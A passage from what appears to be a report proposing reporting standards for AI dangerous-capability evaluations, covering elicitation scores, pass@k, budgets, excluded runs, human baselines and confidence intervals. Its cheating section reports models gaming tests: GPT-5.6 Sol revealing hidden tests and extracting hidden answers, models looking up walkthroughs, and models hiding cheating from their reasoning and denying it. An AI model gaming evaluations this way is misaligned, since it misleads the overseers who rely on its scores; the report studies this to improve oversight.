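Developers could report two scores, one from a fixed public set-up and one from their best elicitation. In an invented example, company A's model scores 40% on the fixed set-up and 70% with A's best scaffold, while company B's scores 50% and 55%. Both companies require extra safeguards at 60%. Readers who saw only the fixed scores would worry more about B's model, even though only A's crosses the threshold. If they saw only the best scores, they couldn't tell whether A's model was more capable or A's engineers were better at elicitation.

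Both scores should come from the same tasks, grading and model variant. If A used its safeguarded model for the fixed score and a variant that never refuses for the best score, some of the 30-point gap could come from refusals. For a threshold decision, it makes sense to take both scores from the variant that refuses less and to report the safeguarded model's results separately.

ARC Prize provides the closest working example. It now plans to publish results from both harnesses, each labelled. But the higher score measures a model's performance with its provider's own memory features, which may be below the best achievable. TNW reported that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed all the levels of ARC-AGI-3 when it ran in a scaffold from Nvidia.

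The most obvious cost is a second run. ARC Prize's 62.7% run cost $26,098 and its 99.9% run $18,817, so the simpler set-up isn't always cheaper. A developer that already invests in elicitation would mainly have to add the fixed run. Somebody would also have to maintain the public scaffold and, after each update, run some of the same models on the old and new versions so that readers could compare scores from before and after the change.

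Readers may also mix up the two scores. After Astra's launch, many outlets, including TNW, compared its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW later corrected its coverage. The like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize had labelled its results clearly, so labels alone won't prevent the confusion. Developers could at least avoid adding to it by never placing a best score beside another model's fixed score.

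A fixed public set-up would also let developers train their models to do well in the scaffold used for comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing models on several scaffolds, which would make this harder and show whether the ranking changes between scaffolds, but each extra scaffold requires another evaluation run.

The best score is harder to check, because a developer that would prefer to stay below a threshold has a reason to stop improving its scaffold early. The checklist should therefore include the hours the team spent and the set-ups it tried. Developers could disclose sensitive methods to an outside body in confidence. If the best score is no higher than the fixed one, readers should ask how hard the team tried, although *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows that a simple scaffold can be the best available. Palisade Research's solution is to let outside teams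 compete to get the highest score from a model, which works only if the developer gives them access.

The case for requiring two scores is strongest for the few tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For those, the developer should base its decision on the best score and publish the fixed one for comparison with other models. For the other benchmarks in a model report, one score with a full description of the set-up is enough.

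## Attempts, budgets and excluded runs

Readers also need to know how many times the model attempted each task, what budget it had for each attempt, and which attempts the developer excluded from the score. Five checklist items cover this.

| Item | Proposed wording | Answer it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | Give the number of attempts at each task and the number that succeeded. State whether any attempt could draw on an earlier one. | "We averaged over multiple runs." |
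| Measure | State whether the score is the success rate of one attempt, success in any of *k*, one attempt chosen from *n*, or a majority vote. If someone or something chose, say how. Always include the single-attempt rate. | "Best of n." |
| Budget | Give the limits on tokens, time, steps and money for each attempt, and the computing resources. Give the number of failed attempts that ended at a limit. | "A generous budget." |
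| Excluded and repeated runs | Give the number of tasks and attempts at each stage from benchmark to score, with the reason for every loss and every rerun. | "We removed invalid runs." |
| Cheating | Define what you counted as cheating and how you looked for it. Give the score with those attempts failed, discarded and passed. | "We saw no significant cheating." |

### Four ways to count success

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, and no attempt affects another. If a developer runs ten attempts, the chance that the task counts as solved depends on the measure.

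| Measure | What counts | Chance of counting as solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | The average success rate of one attempt | 20% |
| pass@10 | Success in any of the ten attempts | 89% |
| Best of ten | One attempt, chosen by a grader who doesn't know the right answer | Usually 20% to 89% |
| Majority vote | The most common of the ten answers | About 4%, if the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time |

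If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so pass@10 is about 89%. The best-of-ten score would also be about 89% if the grader always picked a successful attempt when there was one, but 20% if the grader picked at random.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an early OpenAI coding model on 164 programming problems. The model solved 37.7% of them with a single attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. When the researchers generated 100 attempts but kept only the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. The extra attempts therefore add about 40 points if the user can test them all, but about seven if the user has to choose one without testing.

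Majority vote suits short answers, such as multiple choice. It raises the score on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. It rarely makes sense for attacks or written plans, because separate attempts almost never produce the same one.

A developer might also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best run. McCaslin and colleagues give the mean and maximum as examples of statistics a report might include, but the best run's score isn't pass@k. If a model solves half the tasks in its first run and the other half in its second, its best run scores 50% and its pass@2 is 100%.

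### Calculating pass@k

If a developer made *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. The published score is the average over all tasks.

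With two successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 gives 67%. That formula is correct when *p* is the true success rate, but Chen and colleagues show that its results are too low on average when *p* is an estimate.

Estimating pass@*k* requires at least *k* attempts per problem, and preferably many more. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate it for *k* up to 100.

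Suppose, as before, that B's model solved 14 tasks in all ten attempts, 14 in two of the ten, and seven never. Its score is 48% for one attempt per task, 71% for five and 80% for ten. B can truthfully publish any of these, while developer A, which ran one attempt per task, can publish only its 70%. Ten attempts would still give A 70% if its model always solves the same 28 tasks and never the other 12, but they would solve nearly all 40 if the model solves every task 70% of the time.

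Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how results vary between runs of each task, partly because a model that always fails the same tasks poses a different problem from one that fails unpredictably. The researchers run each task five times. They object that NIST's draft guide treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, even though repeated runs are the only way to measure consistency.

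The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. One model's chances of solving them in a single attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other's are 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per task, the first model solves 53% of the tasks on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because it has a realistic chance at every task while the first almost never solves the hardest one. The second model should therefore concern a regulator more if attackers are likely to keep trying.

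*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that all these calculations assume independent attempts. If an agent keeps notes from one attempt to the next, or its testers rewrite the prompt after three failures, ten attempts are closer to one long attempt with help. The results may be more realistic, but readers can't use them in the formula.

The best settings can also depend on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a success. A developer that tunes its settings for many attempts may therefore understate the single-attempt success rate.

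### Which measure fits which threat

An attacker who has a copy of the target software can try an exploit in private as often as money allows, and will know at once whether it works. Failed attempts are cheap, so pass@k with a large *k* is the right measure. Irregular, an AI security company, has proposed a related measure called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and a model solves the task 20% of the time, the cost per success is about $50.

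Against a live network, the single-attempt rate matters more, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then fix the weakness. An attacker who gets three attempts before anyone reacts has a 49% chance of success with the same model, compared with 89%.

A failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and perhaps weeks of time, and a novice with ten written plans may be unable to tell which one would work. Best of ten, with a grader who knows no more than the novice choosing the plan, is closer to that situation than pass@10, which counts a success if any of the ten plans is correct.

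One test may be relevant to all these threats, so a developer can't choose a single *k* that suits every reader. If the developer publishes the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate pass@k for any *k* up to the number of attempts.

The UK's AISI reports both successes and total attempts for its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed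 a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

Reporting "three of ten" takes no more space than "solved" and lets readers calculate a single-attempt success rate of 30% and, from the formula, a 71% chance of at least one success in three attempts. AISI also states that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so readers know that its results describe an attacker who can fail unnoticed.

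### Budgets

Limits on tokens, time, steps (often called turns) and money aren't interchangeable. A slow server reduces what a model can do in an hour, and a price cut increases what it can do for $10. A token limit also needs a note on whether it counts the earlier work an agent rereads at every step, because a total that includes this rereading is much larger than the text the agent writes.

Computing resources also affect scores, because agents run programs as they work. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were six points higher with the most resources it tested than with the least. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for its tasks, and reports fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 than in 3.0.

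The token budget can make a larger difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that gave older and newer models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose with the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

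AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points each time the budget doubles. A developer that stopped testing at two million tokens could place such a model well below a threshold that the model would cross with more. The larger budget needn't be expensive. At AISI's 50-million limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, although the total adds up over many tasks with several attempts each.

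If a developer reports 40% on a set of hacking tasks without stating the budget, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the remaining tasks or ran out of tokens partway through them. They can't treat the score as the limit of the model's ability, and stating the budget wouldn't change that. When AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, the model was still making progress at the limit. But readers who know the budget can compare it with what an attacker could afford, and if the score stops rising well before the limit, that is some evidence that more tokens wouldn't help that model in that scaffold.

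AISI found this pattern in hacking tasks and cautions that it may not hold for all software engineering. Its sample was large enough to show the effect but too small to measure true success rates precisely.

As with scaffolds, a small fixed budget is better for comparing models, and a large one is better for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a trend. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

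A developer can often report results at two token budgets from one set of runs. If the log records the token count at each success, a 50-million-token attempt also shows whether the model had succeeded by 2.5 million. This works less well if the model is given its token limit and adjusts its pace to fit.

### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that the biggest source of errors in its evaluations was faults in the services through which testers access models. When such a service goes down during an attempt, the fair remedy is to rerun the attempt.

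The rule for rerunning attempts should not depend on their results. If a developer reruns every failure once in case something went wrong, a 20% success rate becomes 36%, and the developer has in effect published pass@2. Developers should rerun only attempts with a fault that can be identified from the log, whether those attempts succeeded or failed.

A run that times out should count as a failure rather than be excluded, because the model had its full budget and didn't finish. The report should label it as a timeout so that readers can see how many failures a larger budget might have prevented.

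Refusals can be hard to find because they can look like sustained effort or ordinary failure. AISI reviewed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's attempts ran to some 800 messages. In those attempts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered with the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program would have recorded the long attempts as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

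Discarding crashed attempts can inflate a score, just as discarding refusals can. Long tasks give a harness more time to crash, so the attempts that remain may be the easy ones.

### Cheating

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

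Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR published the result under three rules:

- **Cheating counts as failure.** The time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. This is METR's usual method.
- **METR discards the attempts.** The horizon is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
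- **Cheating counts as success.** The horizon is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only one figure could therefore judge Sol unremarkable or far ahead of Opus 4.6, depending on which figure it was.

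METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with a skill it may not have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. To judge the risk, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol's capabilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

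In a hacking test, the rule also depends on what the test is for. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that models had sometimes crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. At least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal CVE-Bench contained such a success. The attack worked, but it required a much cruder skill than the one CAISI meant to measure. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from looking up answers or walkthroughs online, which is no evidence of hacking skill.

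Models try to cheat more often than they succeed by cheating, and a report should give both figures. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested for cheating sometimes tried it. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the model that searched the logs may have missed some cases. To the best of AISI's knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores, because its staff review transcripts by hand before publication.

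A claim that no cheating was found means little without a description of how the developer looked for it. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. A developer should therefore state how many transcripts people or software reviewed, and what rules the model had received. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. If a developer can't publish transcripts, NIST suggests sharing information about the test's configuration and the review process.

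### A flow diagram for tasks and attempts

A CONSORT flow diagram adapted to a capability test needs to count both tasks and attempts, because each task is attempted several times. Suppose Developer B tests its next model on the same 40-task benchmark and again plans ten attempts per task.

| Stage | Tasks | Attempts | Lost since the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In benchmark | 40 | – | – |
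| Selected | 35 | 350 planned | 5 tasks that B's computers couldn't run |
| Attempted | 34 | 340 | 1 task that B had no time to start |
| Valid | 34 | 320 | 14 harness crashes and 6 service outages, none of them rerun |
| Scored | 32 | 290 | 18 refusals and 12 attempts in which the model looked up the answer |

An attempt is valid if the equipment worked and the model had its full budget. B then excluded attempts in which the model refused or cheated, which left two tasks with no scored attempts. The model had refused every attempt at one task and looked up the answer in every attempt at the other, so nobody knows whether it could solve either.

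The model succeeded in 145 of the 290 scored attempts, so B publishes a score of 50%. From the diagram, a reader who counts the 30 attempts excluded for refusals or cheating as failures can calculate a score of 145 out of 320, or 45%. If the model could have solved the task honestly in all 30, the score would be 55%.

B should add that 60 of the 145 failures ended at the token limit. If all 60 had succeeded with more tokens, the score would have been 71%, so the budget leaves more doubt about this model than the refusals and the cheating do. A task that lost three attempts to crashes has only seven left, which is enough to calculate pass@5 but not pass@10, unless B reruns those three.

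## Baselines and uncertainty

A reader who knows the tasks, the set-up and the number of attempts can see how a developer arrived at a score of 70%. To interpret that score, the reader also needs to know how well people do on the same tasks and how much the score could change by chance. Six checklist items cover these two points.

| Item | Proposed wording | Answer it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
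| Human group | Give the number of people, their field and experience, and how you recruited them. | "Expert level." |
| Human test | Give the time limit, the time people typically spent, their tools and their pay. List every difference from the model's test in tasks, format or scoring. | "Experts took the same test." |
| Other comparison | If you tested no people, explain why. Give another reference point and keep it in later reports. | "In line with previous models." |
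| Uncertainty | Give a 95% interval and the method. State whether it covers repeated runs, the choice of tasks or both. | "Plus or minus five." |
| Related tasks | Give the number of groups of related tasks, and state whether the interval allows for them. | "We ran 171 tasks." |
| Comparisons | Give the difference between the two scores and its interval, calculated task by task if both models faced the same tasks. | "Our model did better." |

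### Comparing a model with people

For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues consider human experts the most informative baseline in many cases, because the worry is often that a model will let a novice do what previously took an expert. They refer readers to Wei and co-authors (2025) for guidance on human baselines, and cite the same work on several common faults: model reports describe scores as "above human average" without defining whose average, baseline groups are often too small, and testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money.

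STREAM includes a sample entry for an invented group of experts. The table shows what a reader would lose if the developer left out each detail.

| Detail | Sample entry | What readers can't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 15 people | Whether another group would have scored much the same |
| Expertise | PhDs in four biological fields, with 4 to 28 years' experience | Whether the model beat specialists or recent graduates |
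| Recruitment | An existing expert network, referrals and authors of recent papers; 13 of the 15 from the US | Whether the group was unusually strong or weak |
| Pay | $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores | Whether people had a reason to try hard |
| Time | Up to eight hours, with an average of 7.5 minutes per task | Whether people had to rush |
| Tools | Internet and modelling software, but no AI assistants | Whether the model beat experts as they normally work |
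| Match with the model's test | The full test, in a survey format with text boxes | Whether people and the model did the same thing |

The invented experts averaged 62%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 68% would be above their average, but chance could explain the difference. With only five experts whose scores varied as much, the interval would extend at least 18 points either side of the average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", a standard that a handful of volunteers is unlikely to meet.

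An average can also hide the most relevant comparison. The microbiologists in the sample scored 71% on tasks about modifying pathogens and 58% on tasks about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both would beat the group's overall average but score below the microbiologists on pathogen modification. Some testers score people only on tasks in their own field, which will usually raise the human score, so evaluation reports should disclose this too.

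Human participants need good elicitation as much as models do. If they are bored, underpaid or short of time, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation of the model makes it look less dangerous. In STREAM's sample entries, an invented model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, well below the experts, and 63.7%, slightly above them, with extra scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five answers. A developer that published only one of those scores would determine, by its choice of set-up, whether the model appeared better or worse than the experts.

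### Borrowing a baseline from another study

Human studies are slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer to use published expert scores. Google DeepMind could have done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its report compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved somewhat, but not whether it was close to expert level.

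Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to select every correct choice, while Gemini had to pick only one. The experts would probably have scored higher in Gemini's format, so that comparison favours the model.

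The format mismatch could have a large effect, given how far o3's and o1's scores fell in the harder format, but nobody can work out how much to correct the experts' scores. Reed and colleagues disclosed the mismatch in a caption, so readers can discount that test and still use the other five. Google DeepMind could have avoided the problem by also running its model in the experts' format.

### When there is no human baseline

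A developer may have good reasons not to test people. A study may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or its result may be uninformative because older models already score far above experts. McCaslin and colleagues accept either kind of reason. Their sample explanation describes American export controls that would have restricted who could take part and required approvals taking six to 12 months.

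The developer then needs another reference point. If its model isn't among the most capable, the developer can show that a stronger model already on the market scores higher on the same test. This comparison takes little effort and is often convincing, provided the tasks, scoring and set-up are the same for both models.

Comparison with earlier models is riskier for the most capable models. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "ratcheting", in which increasingly capable comparison models obscure how capable the new model is in absolute terms. Suppose a company's models score 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% in successive releases. Each report after the first could truthfully describe the new model as only six points better than the last, even though scores have risen by 18 points in total and may have passed an expert's score. If every report also included the 40% model, readers would see the whole rise.

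A panel of experts can instead set thresholds. In another sample entry, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds of a Delphi survey that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Such thresholds don't change with each release, but they are opinions about what a score means, so a report should describe how the panel reached them and how sure its members were.

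### The interval around a score

If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the evaluation many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

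For Developers A and B from the invented example, the calculation is:

| | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 28/40 = 70% | √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 7.2 points | 56% to 84% |
| Developer B | 28/35 = 80% | √(0.8 × 0.2/35) = 6.8 points | 67% to 93% |
| Difference, B − A | 10 points | √(7.2² + 6.8²) = 9.9 points | −9 to +29 points |

The last row treats the two scores as independent because a reader who has only the totals can't do otherwise. B's true score could be anywhere from nine points below A's to 29 points above it. Each developer would have needed roughly 140 tasks for an interval around a ten-point difference to exclude zero.

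The interval accounts only for chance. B's score still counts success in any of ten attempts, so even a clear statistical difference wouldn't show that B had the better model. The formula also treats B's 35 tasks as a random selection, which they may not be.

### Repeated runs and the choice of tasks

A score can vary because the model succeeds at a task in one run and fails at it in the next. It can also vary because the benchmark happens to contain easy or hard tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Miller shows how they combine. If *V*_tasks is the variance in the model's true success rate from task to task, *V*_runs is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and the model makes *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks, then:

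variance of the score = (*V*_tasks + *V*_runs/*K*)/*n*

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. Even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds, and reducing it further requires more tasks.

B's single-attempt rate was 48%, from ten attempts at each of 35 tasks. If B repeated all those attempts at the same tasks, the score would usually stay within about three points of 48%. For other tasks of the same kind, the interval is about 14 points either side. Treating the 350 attempts as 350 independent tasks would give about five points either side, which is too wide for repeats of the same tasks and too narrow for new ones.

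Under STREAM, developers report an interval but need not state which kind of variation it covers. Its sample entry reports a score of 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, after ten runs of the benchmark. Another sample reports the same score with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If 8.2 points is the standard deviation across the ten runs, it produces almost exactly this interval, so the interval probably leaves out variation due to the choice of tasks. A developer could copy the format in good faith and publish an interval much too narrow for conclusions about other tasks.

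A developer should not lower the model's temperature to make its runs agree. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes all variation between runs but triples the variation between tasks. In a second example, the lower temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Identical results in every run would therefore look precise without measuring the model's ability any better.

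### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), is built around the distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of tasks, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all the tasks that could have been in the benchmark. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of tasks.

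Benchmark accuracy is the right measure if the tasks themselves are the concern. For example, AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on one simulated network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six. When comparing the checkpoints on that network, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and with ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference. AISI would need to test more networks to estimate how well either checkpoint attacks other networks, because even a thousand more attempts on this one wouldn't measure that.

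Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three general benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual knowledge. They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a method that analyses all the results together. In its simplest form, the method assigns each language model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. It treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, so it can estimate performance on tasks outside the benchmark.

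NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, illustrates the results with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For generalized accuracy, all the methods gave similar scores, but the simple average had the widest intervals. Repeated attempts narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave wider intervals than necessary. Some pairs of models could differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set, so a claim that one model is "significantly better" may be supported only for the fixed questions.

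The mixed models also estimated how hard each question was for the language models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of this difficulty. This is a reason for caution when a developer calls its tasks "expert-level" because the task writers labelled them that way.

A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The models were more consistent on each question in the set of word problems about tables than in the set about logical validity, but their performance varied more from one question to another. An average score in a dangerous-capability evaluation could hide a similar difference. One model might always solve a few kinds of attack, while another with the same average solves every kind occasionally.

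The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The method offers some ways to check these assumptions, but a developer with one model and 40 tasks would have far less data for this than Keller and colleagues had. A minimum checklist should therefore require developers to state which accuracy they mean and how they calculated the interval, but should not require mixed models.

### Related tasks

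The standard error formula assumes that success on one task reveals nothing about success on another. This fails if several tasks share a text, a target system or a software flaw. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of related tasks:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*_i − *s̄*)(*s*_j − *s̄*)

Here *s*_i and *s*_j are the results of two different tasks in the same group, *s̄* is the overall score, and the sum covers every ordered pair within a group. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the tasks in each group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as only one task.

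Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The standard error grew by 10% on one reading test and nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. It tripled on another reading test, which has many questions about each passage.

Splitting hacking tasks into steps creates the same problem. The 171 Cybench subtasks behind the 56.1% in *CT0* come from at most 40 tasks, and a model that can't work out the target system may fail several steps of the same task. If the subtasks were independent, the interval would be about ±7 percentage points. If all the steps of a task succeeded or failed together, it would be at least ±15. The actual interval is probably between these, but a reader can't calculate it without knowing which subtasks belong to the same task.

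### Two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models task by task can give a narrower interval than comparing their totals. Suppose B retests its model, this time on all 40 tasks with one attempt each, and the model solves 32. A's model solved 28 of the same 40. From the totals, the interval for B's ten-percentage-point lead is still −9 to +29.

In a paired comparison, each task gets a difference of 1 if only B's model solved it, −1 if only A's did, and 0 if both did or neither did. The standard error is then √(variance of the differences/*n*). The two totals could conceal any of these patterns:

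| Solved by both | Only by B's model | Only by A's model | By neither | Interval for B's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 4 | 0 | 8 | +1 to +19 points |
| 24 | 8 | 4 | 4 | −7 to +27 points |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 | −12 to +32 points |

Pairing narrows the interval most when the same tasks are easy or hard for both models, because the shared difficulty cancels out. In the last row, the models tend to solve different tasks, so the paired interval is wider than the one from the totals. This is unusual, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

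Wang compared thousands of pairs of language models and found that combining pairing (comparing two models' results problem by problem) with repeated attempts can make much smaller differences detectable. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for their total scores to clearly distinguish them. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this to eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

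If a developer doesn't publish results by task, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B on the same 40 tasks, this gives an interval of about 14 points either side of the difference, so a ten-point lead remains uncertain. The rule is based on patterns across many pairs of models and doesn't replace the actual results for a particular pair.

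Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time. Under his illustrative assumptions, that difference is 13 points for a 198-task benchmark with one attempt per task, and 7.5 points with ten attempts. For a 40-task benchmark, it is 30 points with one attempt and 17 with ten. A benchmark that small can show that one model is far better than another, but it will often miss the smaller gaps between rival models. A developer that reports "no significant increase" over its previous model should state how large an increase the test could have detected.

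### Scores near 0% and 100%

The usual confidence interval formula fails at extreme scores, which capability tests often produce. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. With *p* = 1, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty about how the model would do on similar tasks. A model that solves 19 of 20 tasks gets an interval from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible scores.

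*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the problem also affects ordinary scores on small benchmarks. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula for large samples.) The researchers simulated 80,000 sets of results for benchmarks of three, ten, 30 and 100 tasks, with known success rates. Even with 100 tasks, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, were also unreliable.

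For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which performed well in the simulations. For A's 70%, the Wilson interval is 55% to 82%, close to the usual interval. The two diverge when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all *n* tasks, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), and if it solves them all, from *n*/(*n* + 3.84) to 100%. Mythos Preview's perfect score on 35 tasks therefore has an interval from 90% to 100%.

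The correction matters more for a developer that wants to rule out a capability. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 0% on ten hacking scenarios. If each scenario counts as one pass or fail, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 28%, so the result is compatible with success on more than a quarter of similar scenarios. A model would have to fail every task in a set of 73 to bring the upper end down to 5%.

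Paired comparisons can also mislead when the numbers are small. In the first row of the table above, the interval just excludes zero, but the models differed on only four tasks. If they were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for comparisons on small benchmarks. For related tasks, the Bayesian approach was the only one they tested that gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

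### What an interval leaves out

Published confidence intervals may be too narrow even to capture chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported. Wang mentions Messing's work among studies of variation from prompts and from the models that grade answers. The basic formula for standard errors includes neither source of variation.

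Other errors don't come from chance, so more tasks won't reduce them. AISI's hypothetical model scores 5% on a small token budget and 30% on a large one. On 1,000 independent tasks, the interval around the 5% would be less than 1.5 points either side, but this precise result would badly understate what an attacker with the larger budget could do. Weak prompts and scaffolds cause the same kind of error. The International Network also warns that testers can tune the set-up so closely to the benchmark that the score overstates the model's ability.

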